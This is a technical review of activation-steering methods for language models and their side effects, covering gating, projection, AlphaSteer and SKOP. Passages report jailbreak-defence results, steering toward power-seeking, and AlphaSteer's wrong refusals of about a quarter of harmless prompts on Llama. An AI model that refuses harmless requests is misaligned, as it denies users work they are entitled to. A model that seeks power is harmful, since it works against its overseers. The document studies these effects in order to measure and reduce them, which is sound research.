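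*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) compares steering with prompting, the obvious alternative, on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. It uses difference-of-means vectors to control topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

On the smallest Llama model, unsteered news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised it to 0.27, and steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, prompting gave about as much control as steering. Steering at strengths above 2 damaged the quality of the summaries on every model, while prompting barely affected it.

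As the steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common when steering sentiment than when steering readability, perhaps because a change of style does not require new content.

Braun and colleagues found only one clear side effect among the four properties. Steering toward toxicity made the summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity, so this pair is also asymmetric. The low count is consistent with the 22 to 33 side effects per vector in the larger study, because four quite different properties offer few chances to find side effects.

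Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining a prompt with steering, and judged this the best compromise at moderate strengths. On Gemma 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about ±0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a different steering method on two Llama models. There, the combination still had the loss of coherence and accuracy that steering caused on its own. Adding a prompt probably helps only if the user then steers less strongly. On one Qwen model in Braun and colleagues' tests, adding a prompt at strengths above 1 made the summaries worse than steering alone did.

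They also tried steering only when the text needed it. At each token, the software located the hidden state on the line between the average negative and average positive training examples:

position = (h − m₋) · (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖²

Here m₋ and m₊ are the two averages, so the position is 0 at m₋ and 1 at m₊. The software did not change tokens whose position was above 1. On Gemma 4B, skipping these tokens reduced the damage to the text in every setting tested, but usually weakened the intended effect too. The effect on readability fell by 0.18 on news and 0.41 on scientific papers, while the measure of damage fell by 0.07 and 0.08. Effect and damage are on different scales, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

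Siu and colleagues decided whether to steer once for each prompt, by checking how closely its hidden state matched those of prompts that called for steering. For removing refusal, this kept nearly the full effect with far less entanglement than unrestricted steering. It failed for bias because the test prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the method steered when it should not have.

### A direct comparison that includes gradient steps

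*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 23 methods, including gradient steering, on two Gemma models, using 11 measures of side effects. Every steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than the paper's main prompting method also had larger average side effects. The result held under at least 99.8% of randomly chosen weightings of the 11 measures, and under about 90% when the weightings favoured only a few measures.

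One of the 23, ODESteer, trains a nonlinear classifier on hidden states and follows its gradient in ten small steps. StepODESteer uses the same classifier but takes a single step. The table gives results for English prompts on Gemma-2-9B. A judge scored each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the user's request, and how fluent it was. Methods with adjustable strength ran at the strength that best balanced the three scores.

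| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR (learned vectors, strength varies by token) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Linear-probe vector | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ODESteer (ten gradient steps) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| StepODESteer (one gradient step) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
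| Vector from randomly labelled examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The gradient methods did badly. With ten steps, the gain in the concept was barely larger than with the random vector, and fluency fell more than with the difference-of-means vector. Taking ten steps instead of one halved both the loss of fluency and the gain in the concept. On the smaller model, the gains were again small, 0.04 with ten steps and 0.06 with one, although ten steps reduced fluency less than the difference-of-means vector did.

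Gains this small would result if the classifier's gradient pointed along directions that separate the training examples but have little influence on the text. The classifier used 8,000 features and was trained on only 144 labelled responses per concept, so it may also have fitted chance patterns in the sample. Yang and colleagues did not test gradients carried back through later layers, which PPLM uses, and K-Steering's same-layer gradients did well in its own evaluation. Still, the result is good evidence that recomputing the direction for each text does not by itself reduce side effects.

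Their other results show that side effects can also depend on the prompt. On the smaller model, they repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, with interventions built from their usual training data. With most methods, the model expressed the concept about as well as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods reduced relevance more than they did in English. A test in one language can therefore understate a method's side effects in another.

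### What each kind of measure detects

How large the side effects appear depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each of their 11 measures, and the rankings did not fully agree. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the others.

Benchmark accuracy can barely change even when steering severely damages a model's writing. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used fixed vectors to give two models personas such as "evil" and "humorous". For five of the six personas, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where a judge found the models' writing incoherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes similar results from earlier work, in which moderate steering lowered MMLU by only a couple of points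 while strong steering degraded open-ended text. This may be partly because a multiple-choice answer can be a single token, whereas in a long text each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. K-Steering's unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that its gradient steps had no side effects.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, weak steering sometimes raised MMLU scores, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when they reversed the direction. In their overall score, a gain on one measure can cancel a loss on another, while the entanglement formula counts both as changes. The same results could therefore look harmless by the overall score but substantial by the entanglement formula.

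Perplexity can detect garbled text but is unreliable for other problems. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen toward a persona and away from it, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions, but coherence collapsed much sooner when they steered toward the persona. Ong and colleagues accepted only steering strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20%, and still found 22 to 33 side effects per vector.

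These studies used an unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the steered text. Xu and colleagues instead measured how well the steered model predicts existing text, and found that PPLM worsened predictions more for tweets mentioning minorities than for other tweets. They could see this difference only because they had separated the two groups.

Judge models can detect changes in tone, honesty or helpfulness that the other measures miss, but only if someone thought to ask about them. They also need the right information, since a judge that is given a summary without the article can't identify which events the model invented. Judges' agreement with people can be modest too. Yang and colleagues cite a test of the same judge and instructions in which its ratings correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters.

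Output divergence, measured as the KL divergence between next-token distributions, registers any change in the probabilities, so it doesn't require a list of behaviours to test. Siu and colleagues used it as a filter, rejecting any setting with an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. The filter excluded some harmful settings, since removing it often more than doubled entanglement. However, the entanglement of more than 10% on Llama occurred with the filter in place. An average over ordinary instructions gives little weight to a change that appears mainly in particular situations, for example when a user asks for approval of a bad idea. The divergence also includes the intended change, unless the researcher uses an off-target KL divergence to separate it from the side effects.

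## Do output penalties, smaller steps and selective timing limit the damage?

A user who keeps the attribute direction can still choose when and how far to move along it. PPLM also uses two methods to keep its output close to the unsteered model's.

### Tying the output to the unsteered model

PPLM computes the next-token distribution with and without the change to the cache, and subtracts a small multiple of the KL divergence between them from the attribute score:

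objective = log p(attribute | H + ΔH) − 0.01 × KL(steered, unsteered)

Each update then follows the gradient of this combined objective. Dathathri and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.01 worked well across tasks.

At that coefficient the penalty is mild. A KL divergence of 1, more than ten times the divergence in the earlier example with "your", adds only as much to the loss as a 1% fall in the attribute's probability. The penalty has no effect on the first update, because the two distributions are still identical and its gradient is zero. It matters more once the attribute is present. At an attribute probability of 0.99, log p can rise by only another 0.01, so the penalty can turn the next step back toward the unsteered output, whereas normalised steps would otherwise keep pushing toward the attribute.

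After the updates, PPLM mixes the two distributions by a weighted geometric mean:

p_final(token) ∝ p_steered(token)^w × p_unsteered(token)^(1−w)

The weight w was 0.95 for sentiment, 0.9 for detoxification and most topics, and 0.8 for religion. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the unsteered model gives "the" 0.9 and "science" 0.1, and that steering changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. With w = 0.8:

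"the": 0.4^0.8 × 0.9^0.2 ≈ 0.470

"science": 0.6^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.419

Dividing each by their sum gives 0.53 and 0.47, so the mixing lowers "science" from 0.60 to 0.47. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.50. The difference is larger for words to which the unsteered model gives a probability near zero. If it had given "science" only 0.001, the geometric mean would cut 0.60 to 0.26, and the ordinary average only to 0.48. Mixing therefore protects fluency by keeping out words that make little sense at that point.

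Both restraints act only on the next-token distribution. Suppose a step changes what the hidden states for "The doctor" encode about the doctor's sex. If the step leaves the prediction of the next word, "walked", unchanged, the KL divergence is zero and the mixing has no effect. The change shows up several words later, when the text needs a pronoun, and the steered distribution still has 80% to 95% of the weight there. Once "he" is in the text, the unsteered model also uses it to predict "his", so the two distributions agree again even though the story has changed.

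There is little evidence on how much each restraint helps. Dathathri and colleagues used both restraints whenever they took gradient steps, so both were in place when sentiment steering reduced fluency.

### Why short steps cost less

Near the starting point, the gain in the attribute score is proportional to the step size ε. The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered outputs behaves differently. It is zero when ε is zero and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum, where its slope is zero. For small steps:

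gain ≈ aε

divergence ≈ bε²

Here a and b depend on the direction and the text. Halving the step halves the gain but cuts the divergence to a quarter. For example, if two words are equally likely, adding 0.2 to the logit of one raises its probability by 0.050, with a KL divergence of 0.0050. Adding 0.1 raises it by 0.025, with a divergence of 0.0012.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a matching result for difference-of-means vectors. In an idealised model that has learned its training data perfectly, steering with strength α raises the average loss by about

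½ V α²

where V is the variance, across possible next tokens, of how much the vector shifts each logit. A vector that raised every logit equally would cost nothing, because the softmax function would cancel it out. In this idealised model, the rise in loss is itself a KL divergence between the unsteered and steered outputs.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the U-shape around zero strength in all eleven models they tested, using a million tokens of web text, although a small step could in principle lower a real model's loss because the model has not learned its data perfectly. The probability of the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, so a short step does little when the concept starts out unlikely. When its logit rises by 0.1, an attribute with a probability of 0.5 gains about 0.025, but one with a probability of 0.01 gains only 0.001. This is consistent with PPLM needing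 steps two or three times the usual size when the opening and the topic were an unlikely pair.

Repeating short steps reduces their advantage. As long as the approximation holds, fifteen updates in the same direction amount to one step fifteen times as long, with fifteen times the gain of a single update but 225 times the divergence. PPLM's topic steering can update a single position fifteen times, so a small α does not guarantee a small change.

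KL divergence also builds up over a long text, because the total is the sum of the average divergences at each token. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token response reaches 5, so a typical steered response is about 150 times as likely under the steered model as under the unsteered one.

The loss stops rising at very large strengths because the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength grows, the model's final rescaling leaves only the steering vector's direction. When they steered toward "evil" at a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous". They suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss within a set limit.

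### Letting the hidden state set the strength

The simplest form of selective timing is to stop steering early. Dathathri and colleagues show two samples that collapsed into repetitions of "experiment" and "science" when steered toward science at α = 0.03. When they stopped updating the cache after 20 tokens, the same openings led to much more readable text.

A gate makes the decision token by token. It is a function g that reads the hidden state h and sets how much of a steering vector v to add:

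h′ = h + g(h) v

Researchers built the gates described below for interventions fixed in advance, mostly steering vectors, and not for gradient steps. But with a linear probe, an unnormalised gradient step is a fixed vector scaled by 1 − p, which acts as a gate. Normalising the step removes that factor.

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a gate separately from the steering vector. DSAS fits a logistic probe at each layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones, then multiplies the steering strength by the probe's estimated probability of toxicity. The probe learns from each sentence's average hidden state because the toxic tokens aren't labelled, but it scores individual tokens during generation.

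The comparison below shows toxicity scores, in percent. Each method uses the strength that gave it the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Probe direction, constant strength | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Probe direction, MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
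| Probe direction, DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| Difference of means, constant strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means, DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

MERA moves a hidden state only as far as needed to bring the predicted probability of toxicity down to a threshold. With a linear probe, this is a gradient step whose length varies by token, so MERA is the closest of these methods to gradient steering. It outperformed steering with constant strength along the probe direction on all three models, and DSAS outperformed both.

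In one qualitative test, the researchers steered a model away from mentioning bananas. At constant strength, the vector turned the opening of a story about an old man into text about computer code. With the gate, the text remained a story about an old man even at twice the overall strength.

Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are rarely toxic, so the gate stays mostly closed on them. The results therefore show less damage to text that needs no steering, but give little evidence about side effects where the gate opens. Steering may be stronger there than without a gate, because DSAS works best at a higher overall strength. For one steering method on Gemma, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues estimate that the right strength is 2.84 times the ungated one.

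The gate also makes mistakes. On 600 comments held out from probe training, it was right 76% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Within toxic posts, a token that people had marked toxic got a higher gate value than an unmarked one in only 70% to 76% of comparisons. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training data, the gate settled near 0.5 and steered everything at about half strength, which loses the benefit of the gate but adds no new harm.

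A biased gate could be worse than a noisy one. If it learned to treat mentions of minorities as toxic, as PPLM's classifier did, it would turn on steering for harmless mentions and concentrate the side effects in that text.

CAST fails in the opposite way. It checks once whether to steer, then steers the whole response or none of it. On Gemma its trigger seldom fired, so MMLU accuracy stayed intact, but toxicity fell by less than a quarter.

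### Training the gates and vectors together

MAT-STEER, from the group that developed GrAInS, handles several attributes at once. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each attribute its own vector and its own gate, which ranges from 0 to 1:

h′ = h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂ + …

The software makes this edit at one layer, for the tokens of the user's question, and then restores the hidden state's original length.

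Training adjusts the gates and vectors to make edited hidden states from bad responses resemble those from good ones. It compares the two groups as whole distributions, so it does not need a good and a bad answer to the same question. Three penalties restrain the edits:

- The sum of g² over good examples discourages steering where nothing is wrong.
- The sum of g over bad examples keeps most gates nearly closed even there.
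- The squared cosine between each pair of vectors discourages one attribute's vector from cancelling another's.

The cosine penalty covers only the attributes being steered, so it does not protect any other behaviour.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-STEER raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test, and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test. LITO, the strongest rival steering method overall, reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. On TruthfulQA, the penalty that discourages steering on good examples evidently mattered more than the cosine penalty, which keeps the steering vectors apart. Dropping the first cut the score to 57.4%, while dropping the second cut it only to 59.7%.

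The toxicity gate was selective but not fully closed on neutral text, averaging 0.61 on 100 toxic samples and 0.08 on 100 neutral ones. Nguyen and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which tokens to edit. MAT-STEER scored 61.9% on TruthfulQA, against 58.1% for editing every token and 54.4% for editing random ones. However, the unsteered score matches their result for Qwen and the MAT-STEER score matches their result for Llama, so MAT-STEER's lead may partly come from mixing two models.

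The evidence on MAT-STEER's side effects is limited. Adding science questions as a fourth task lowered average accuracy on the original three tests by 0.32 points, compared with 2.74 points for fine-tuning. Those three tests measure attributes that MAT-STEER was steering, so they would not detect changes in anything else.

### Contextual gates

CLAS removes the limits of 0 and 1. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep a fixed vector v at each layer and compute its strength from the current hidden state:

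α(h) = c · h + b

The strength can be large, zero or negative. Training adjusts c and b at each layer to make the model better at predicting ten example responses that show the desired behaviour. In one demonstration, CLAS pushed the sentiment of two fields in a structured record in opposite directions and left a third field unchanged, which steering at a constant strength cannot do.

Across 11 tasks, CLAS averaged 86.5% accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 65.1% for steering at constant strength, and 83.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 73.8%. Averaged over four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics but only from 86.0% to 87.5% on positive sentiment.

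Better timing probably explains only part of CLAS's results. With a random direction in place of the steering vector, CLAS still reached 72.4% on Qwen, more than a well-chosen direction achieved at constant strength. Training the gate therefore teaches the model something about the task regardless of which direction is used.

Hsu and colleagues also steered models toward each of three tasks separately and tested them on all 11. CLAS was among the methods that did the least damage to the other tasks. But when the target was refusing unsafe requests, or complying with them, steering at constant strength did about as well. So the evidence that CLAS improves the intended behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces side effects.

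In the same experiments, DSAS scored within three points of constant-strength steering when both used the main type of steering vector. This need not contradict the DSAS results, because the tests differ. Every prompt in the 11 tasks called for steering, so a gate that turns steering off when it isn't needed could add little.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) extended CLAS to several attributes at once. It paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, for example answering formally in Polish, and tested the combinations on nine models. The score combines success on each attribute with the relevance of the answer.

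| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CLAS, gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| CLAS, gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

Separately trained gates do worse because each one receives hidden states that the other attribute's vector has already changed, and its training included no such states. Gates can also fail by shrinking toward zero or never opening. When training gates for single attributes, Gurgurov and colleagues try to prevent this by penalising the squared distance between the gate's strength and the best constant strength. Results were substantially worse without this penalty.

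K-Steering was the only method in this comparison that recomputed a gradient, and it scored below constant-strength steering. Adapting the strength seems to have helped more than adapting the direction, although the jointly trained gates also benefited from training on responses that showed both attributes. Gurgurov and colleagues also tried MAT-STEER but could not tune it well, and its second attribute often had little visible effect. They do not treat this as proof that the method fails in general.

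They measured the damage to general knowledge on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using two Llama models. Unsteered accuracy averaged 70.7%. Steering two attributes at constant strength lowered it to 41.6%, while jointly trained gates kept it at 63.9%. The gates avoided about three quarters of the loss, but the remaining loss grew with each added attribute, from 2.6 points for one to 6.8 for two and 9.5 for three.

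## Can the step be kept away from features chosen for protection?

A gate changes how far the hidden state moves but not the direction it moves in. If the user knows which features must stay the same, the software can change the direction instead by removing the part of the gradient that would alter them.

In the worked example, the gradient of the probe's logit is g = (3, 4, 0). A normalised step of length 0.1 is (0.06, 0.08, 0), which raises the logit by 0.5. Suppose the user wants to protect another feature, with direction (0, 1, 0). Removing the gradient's component along that direction leaves (3, 0, 0), and rescaling it gives the step (0.1, 0, 0). The protected feature's reading no longer changes, but the logit rises by only 0.3. Raising it by 0.5 would take a step of length 0.167.

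### What the projection costs

The general operation is an orthogonal projection. The software first replaces the protected directions with unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that span the same space and are at right angles to one another. It then computes

g⊥ = g − (q₁ · g)q₁ − … − (q_k · g)q_k

δ = ε g⊥ / ‖g⊥‖

Making the protected directions orthogonal before subtracting matters when they overlap. Suppose the user protects both (0, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Subtracting the part of the gradient along the first, and then the part of the remainder along the second, gives (1.08, −1.44, 0). A step in that direction changes the first protected feature and lowers the score. Making the two directions orthogonal first leaves zero after the subtraction, because the gradient lies in the plane they span. No short step can therefore raise this score without changing at least one of the protected features.

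*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to fixed vectors. From each factor's vector, it removes the component in the span of the other factors' vectors, including a placebo vector, and rescales the rest to unit length.

The price follows from the formula. The removed part of the gradient is at right angles to g⊥, so

gain = g · δ = ε‖g⊥‖ = ε‖g‖ sin φ

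where φ is the angle between the gradient and the space that the protected directions span. Protection keeps a fraction sin φ of the gain, and the step must be 1/sin φ times as long to make up the difference. In the worked example, sin φ is 0.6. To a linear approximation, no other step of the same length gains more while leaving the protected readings unchanged.

Protecting a feature reduces the step's gain most when the feature's direction is close to the gradient, and these are also the features that an unprotected step would change most. Protecting a hundred random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically leaves √(1 − 100/4,096), or about 99%, of the gain. Protecting a single feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the gradient leaves only 44%, and recovering the rest takes a step 2.3 times as long.

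Projecting the step can increase the change in features missing from the list. In the worked example, a feature with direction (1, 0, 0) changes by 0.06 under the original step and by 0.1 under the projected one. If the user lengthens the projected step to recover the full gain, the feature changes by 0.167.

Other methods orthogonalise the vectors for several attributes that the user wants to steer together. MAT-STEER's cosine penalty has the same aim. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the hidden states so that each trait has its own coordinate. Two of its traits, coordination and power, had a correlation of 0.87. If two feature directions had a cosine that high, removing one from the other would leave about half of the gain.

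In *GEMS* (2026), combining three steering vectors without orthogonalising them moved the hidden states at layer 17, one of the steered layers, about 2.3 times as far from their unsteered values as combining them with orthogonalisation. Part of the difference may arise because vectors that point in similar directions have a longer sum. Three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 have a sum of length 2.8, compared with 1.7 for three orthogonal ones.

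The overlap between two attributes also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found pairs that were nearly orthogonal at one depth and strongly opposed at another. The software therefore has to measure the protected directions at the layer it edits, and a projection that removes little of the step at that layer may remove much more at another.

### Protecting inputs instead of features

Researchers use the term "null-space constraint" for two kinds of protection. A matrix's null space is the set of vectors it maps to zero. If the rows of a matrix F are the protected feature directions, orthogonal projection keeps the step δ in the null space of F, so Fδ = 0 for every input.

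Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, protect inputs instead. Their method steers a model toward refusing harmful requests, and they want the edit to vanish on harmless ones. A learned matrix Δ computes the edit from the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

To find Δ, they record the hidden state at the last token of many harmless prompts and look for directions in which these states have almost no component. These directions are the eigenvectors of H Hᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues, where the columns of H are the recorded states. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the software treats a chosen percentage of the smallest as zero. It restricts Δ to act only on the corresponding directions, then fits Δ by regularised least squares so that Δh is close to a fixed refusal vector r on harmful prompts.

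Suppose harmless prompts always give hidden states of the form (a, b, 0), harmful ones give (a, b, 2), and r is (1, 0, 0). If a matrix maps (a, b, c) to (c/2, 0, 0), adding its output to the hidden state leaves every harmless state unchanged and adds r to every harmful one. The edit changes the first entry, which harmless prompts also use. AlphaSteer thus controls when the hidden state moves, as a gate does, but does not protect any feature once it moves.

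Normalising the edit would remove AlphaSteer's protection of harmless prompts, because it would scale a nearly zero edit up to full length. A projected gradient step can be normalised without this problem, because it stays orthogonal to the protected directions at any length.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven jailbreak attacks, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. The general score averages results on two sets of mathematics problems, an instruction-following test, and safe questions that a model might wrongly refuse.

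| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Refusal vector on every input | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks resisted | 48.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| | General score | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks resisted | 20.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| | General score | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attacks resisted | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| | General score | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

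The constraint prevents most of the damage on these tests. But it covers only the sampled hidden states and their linear combinations, and those only approximately, so a harmless prompt of another kind can still trigger the edit.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, looked for such prompts. For each model, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each one, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten similar harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts kept the request's structure, and half reused its harmful words. The figures below were measured before and after applying AlphaSteer.

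| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | 66.5% → 61.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 87.7% | 97.1% → 73.8% | 68.3% → 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 65.8% | 98.8% → 94.8% | 58.4% → 48.2% |

Llama lost the least on MMLU but wrongly refused about a quarter of the similar harmless prompts. In the original tests, it answered 91.2% of the safe questions, down from 92.4%. The type of question probably explains much of the gap. Many of the original safe questions contain dangerous-sounding words, whereas Canesse and colleagues found that Llama's wrong refusals came mainly from prompts with the same structure as a harmful request.

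Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also compared AlphaSteer with their own gated method, DSAS, at reducing toxicity. DSAS balanced toxicity and MMLU accuracy better on all three models, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. AlphaSteer is designed for refusal, so this result is weaker evidence against it than the wrong refusals are.

### Protecting attention to important tokens

A user may not know which features to protect, but may still want the model to keep using the important parts of the prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents SKOP, which protects this use of the prompt when steering adds a fixed vector r, a difference of means, to the queries in each attention head. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.

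Attention scores each earlier token j by q · k_j / √d′, where q is the query, k_j is the token's key and d′ is their length. Adding λr to the query changes the difference between the scores of tokens a and b by

λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d′

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. For example, if a price scores 2 and an unimportant word scores 0, the price gets 88% of the attention. If steering reduces the difference to 1, the price gets 73%.

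On ordinary tasks, most attention goes to a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward seeking power, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the total attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

Their first remedy adapted AlphaSteer's construction by removing from r the main directions in which keys vary, so that steering would leave all attention weights nearly unchanged. This restored general ability but largely stopped the steering, even when the removed directions accounted for only 20% of the keys' variance. Steering through the queries works by changing attention weights, so holding them all nearly fixed prevents it.

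SKOP protects only the balance between the focus tokens and the tail. On 4,000 calibration examples, it collects the differences between focus keys and tail keys and computes their average outer product:

Σ = average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that shift the most attention between the two groups. SKOP removes enough of them from r to cover 90% of the total, but only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb the balance most, as measured by rᵀΣr / ‖r‖². Attention can still move from one focus token to another.

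The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. A judge model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4. The ability tests cover instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Measure | Unsteered | Original vector | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| TruthfulQA score | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
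| Average of four ability tests | 59.6% | 26.6% | 55.5% |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering and avoided most of the loss in ability. A control experiment showed that this was not just because projection shortens the vector. Shortening the vectors in the same heads by the same amount, without changing their direction, gave a similar TruthfulQA score (64.5, against 64.1 for SKOP) but much lower accuracy on two of the ability tests (36.4%, against 62.6%).

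Luo and colleagues also split the vector in the selected heads and steered with each part alone. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA and 21% of its loss in accuracy. The part it removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss.

The model's errors also fit this explanation. When Llama was steered toward power-seeking with the original vector, it wrongly claimed that necessary information was missing from mathematics problems in 11% of its answers. One problem stated the price of a pizza, but the model replied that the pizza had no price. With SKOP, the model made this kind of error in 1% of answers, and its power-seeking score was almost as high (2.43, compared with 2.50). In a retrieval test with 16,000 tokens of text, the model found the right item 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with the original vector and 88.2% with SKOP.

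The benefit of adding more protection shrank quickly. For power-seeking steering on Gemma, removing two directions from each selected head raised average ability from 12.6% to 43.6%. Removing 44, the usual number, raised it to 50.0%, and removing 180 to 50.6%, still short of the unsteered 57.0%. The power-seeking score fell from 2.61 with no projection to 2.49 with two directions removed, 2.25 with 44 and 2.09 with 180. How much steering SKOP gives up on Gemma is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison lists the original vector at 1.93 rather than 2.61, which is below SKOP's 2.25.

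SKOP could in principle project a gradient taken with respect to the queries, but nobody has shown that this would preserve as much of the steering effect. Extending SKOP to the residual stream is harder, because an edit there changes the queries, keys, values and feedforward input all at once.

### Editing only selected features

Instead of listing what the step must avoid, a researcher can list what it may change. A sparse autoencoder makes this possible by encoding a hidden state x as a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and decoding the list into an approximation x̂. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, change only the strengths of selected features, decode the new list and add back the error x − x̂. If feature j has the decoder vector d_j, the result is

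x′ = x + α × (sum of s_j d_j over the selected features)

where α is the steering strength and s_j is the difference in the feature's average strength between texts with and without the attribute. The edit therefore lies entirely in the span of the selected decoder vectors.

The edit can still change the readings of features outside the selection, because decoder vectors can overlap like any other feature directions. The software doesn't change those features' entries in the list, but later layers receive only the hidden state.

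Zhou and colleagues steered sentiment, topic and style in diffusion language models, which start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions together over many steps. They used 20 features for each target. One version applied the same strength at every step, and the other concentrated the edit on the steps where the attribute normally forms. In the model MDLM, for example, half of the change in the topic features occurred within the first 2% of the process, compared with 23% for sentiment.

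Each cell below gives a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target attribute, followed by a judge's fluency score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Unsteered | Difference-of-means vector | Selected features, constant | Selected features, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 69.9%, 1.34 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.1%, 2.12 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 |
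| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 52.8%, 3.41 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 |
| DREAM | 30.8%, 3.75 | 95.5%, 2.96 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 |

Selected features worked clearly better than the ordinary vector on MDLM, but on DREAM the ordinary vector gave almost as much control with much better fluency. Selecting features also did not prevent changes in other attributes. On MDLM, the average shift in untargeted attributes reached 57 percentage points at constant strength and 33 with timing. Some of this shift is natural, since positive reviews may also be more formal. Adding lower-ranked features made the interference worse because more of them also encoded related attributes.

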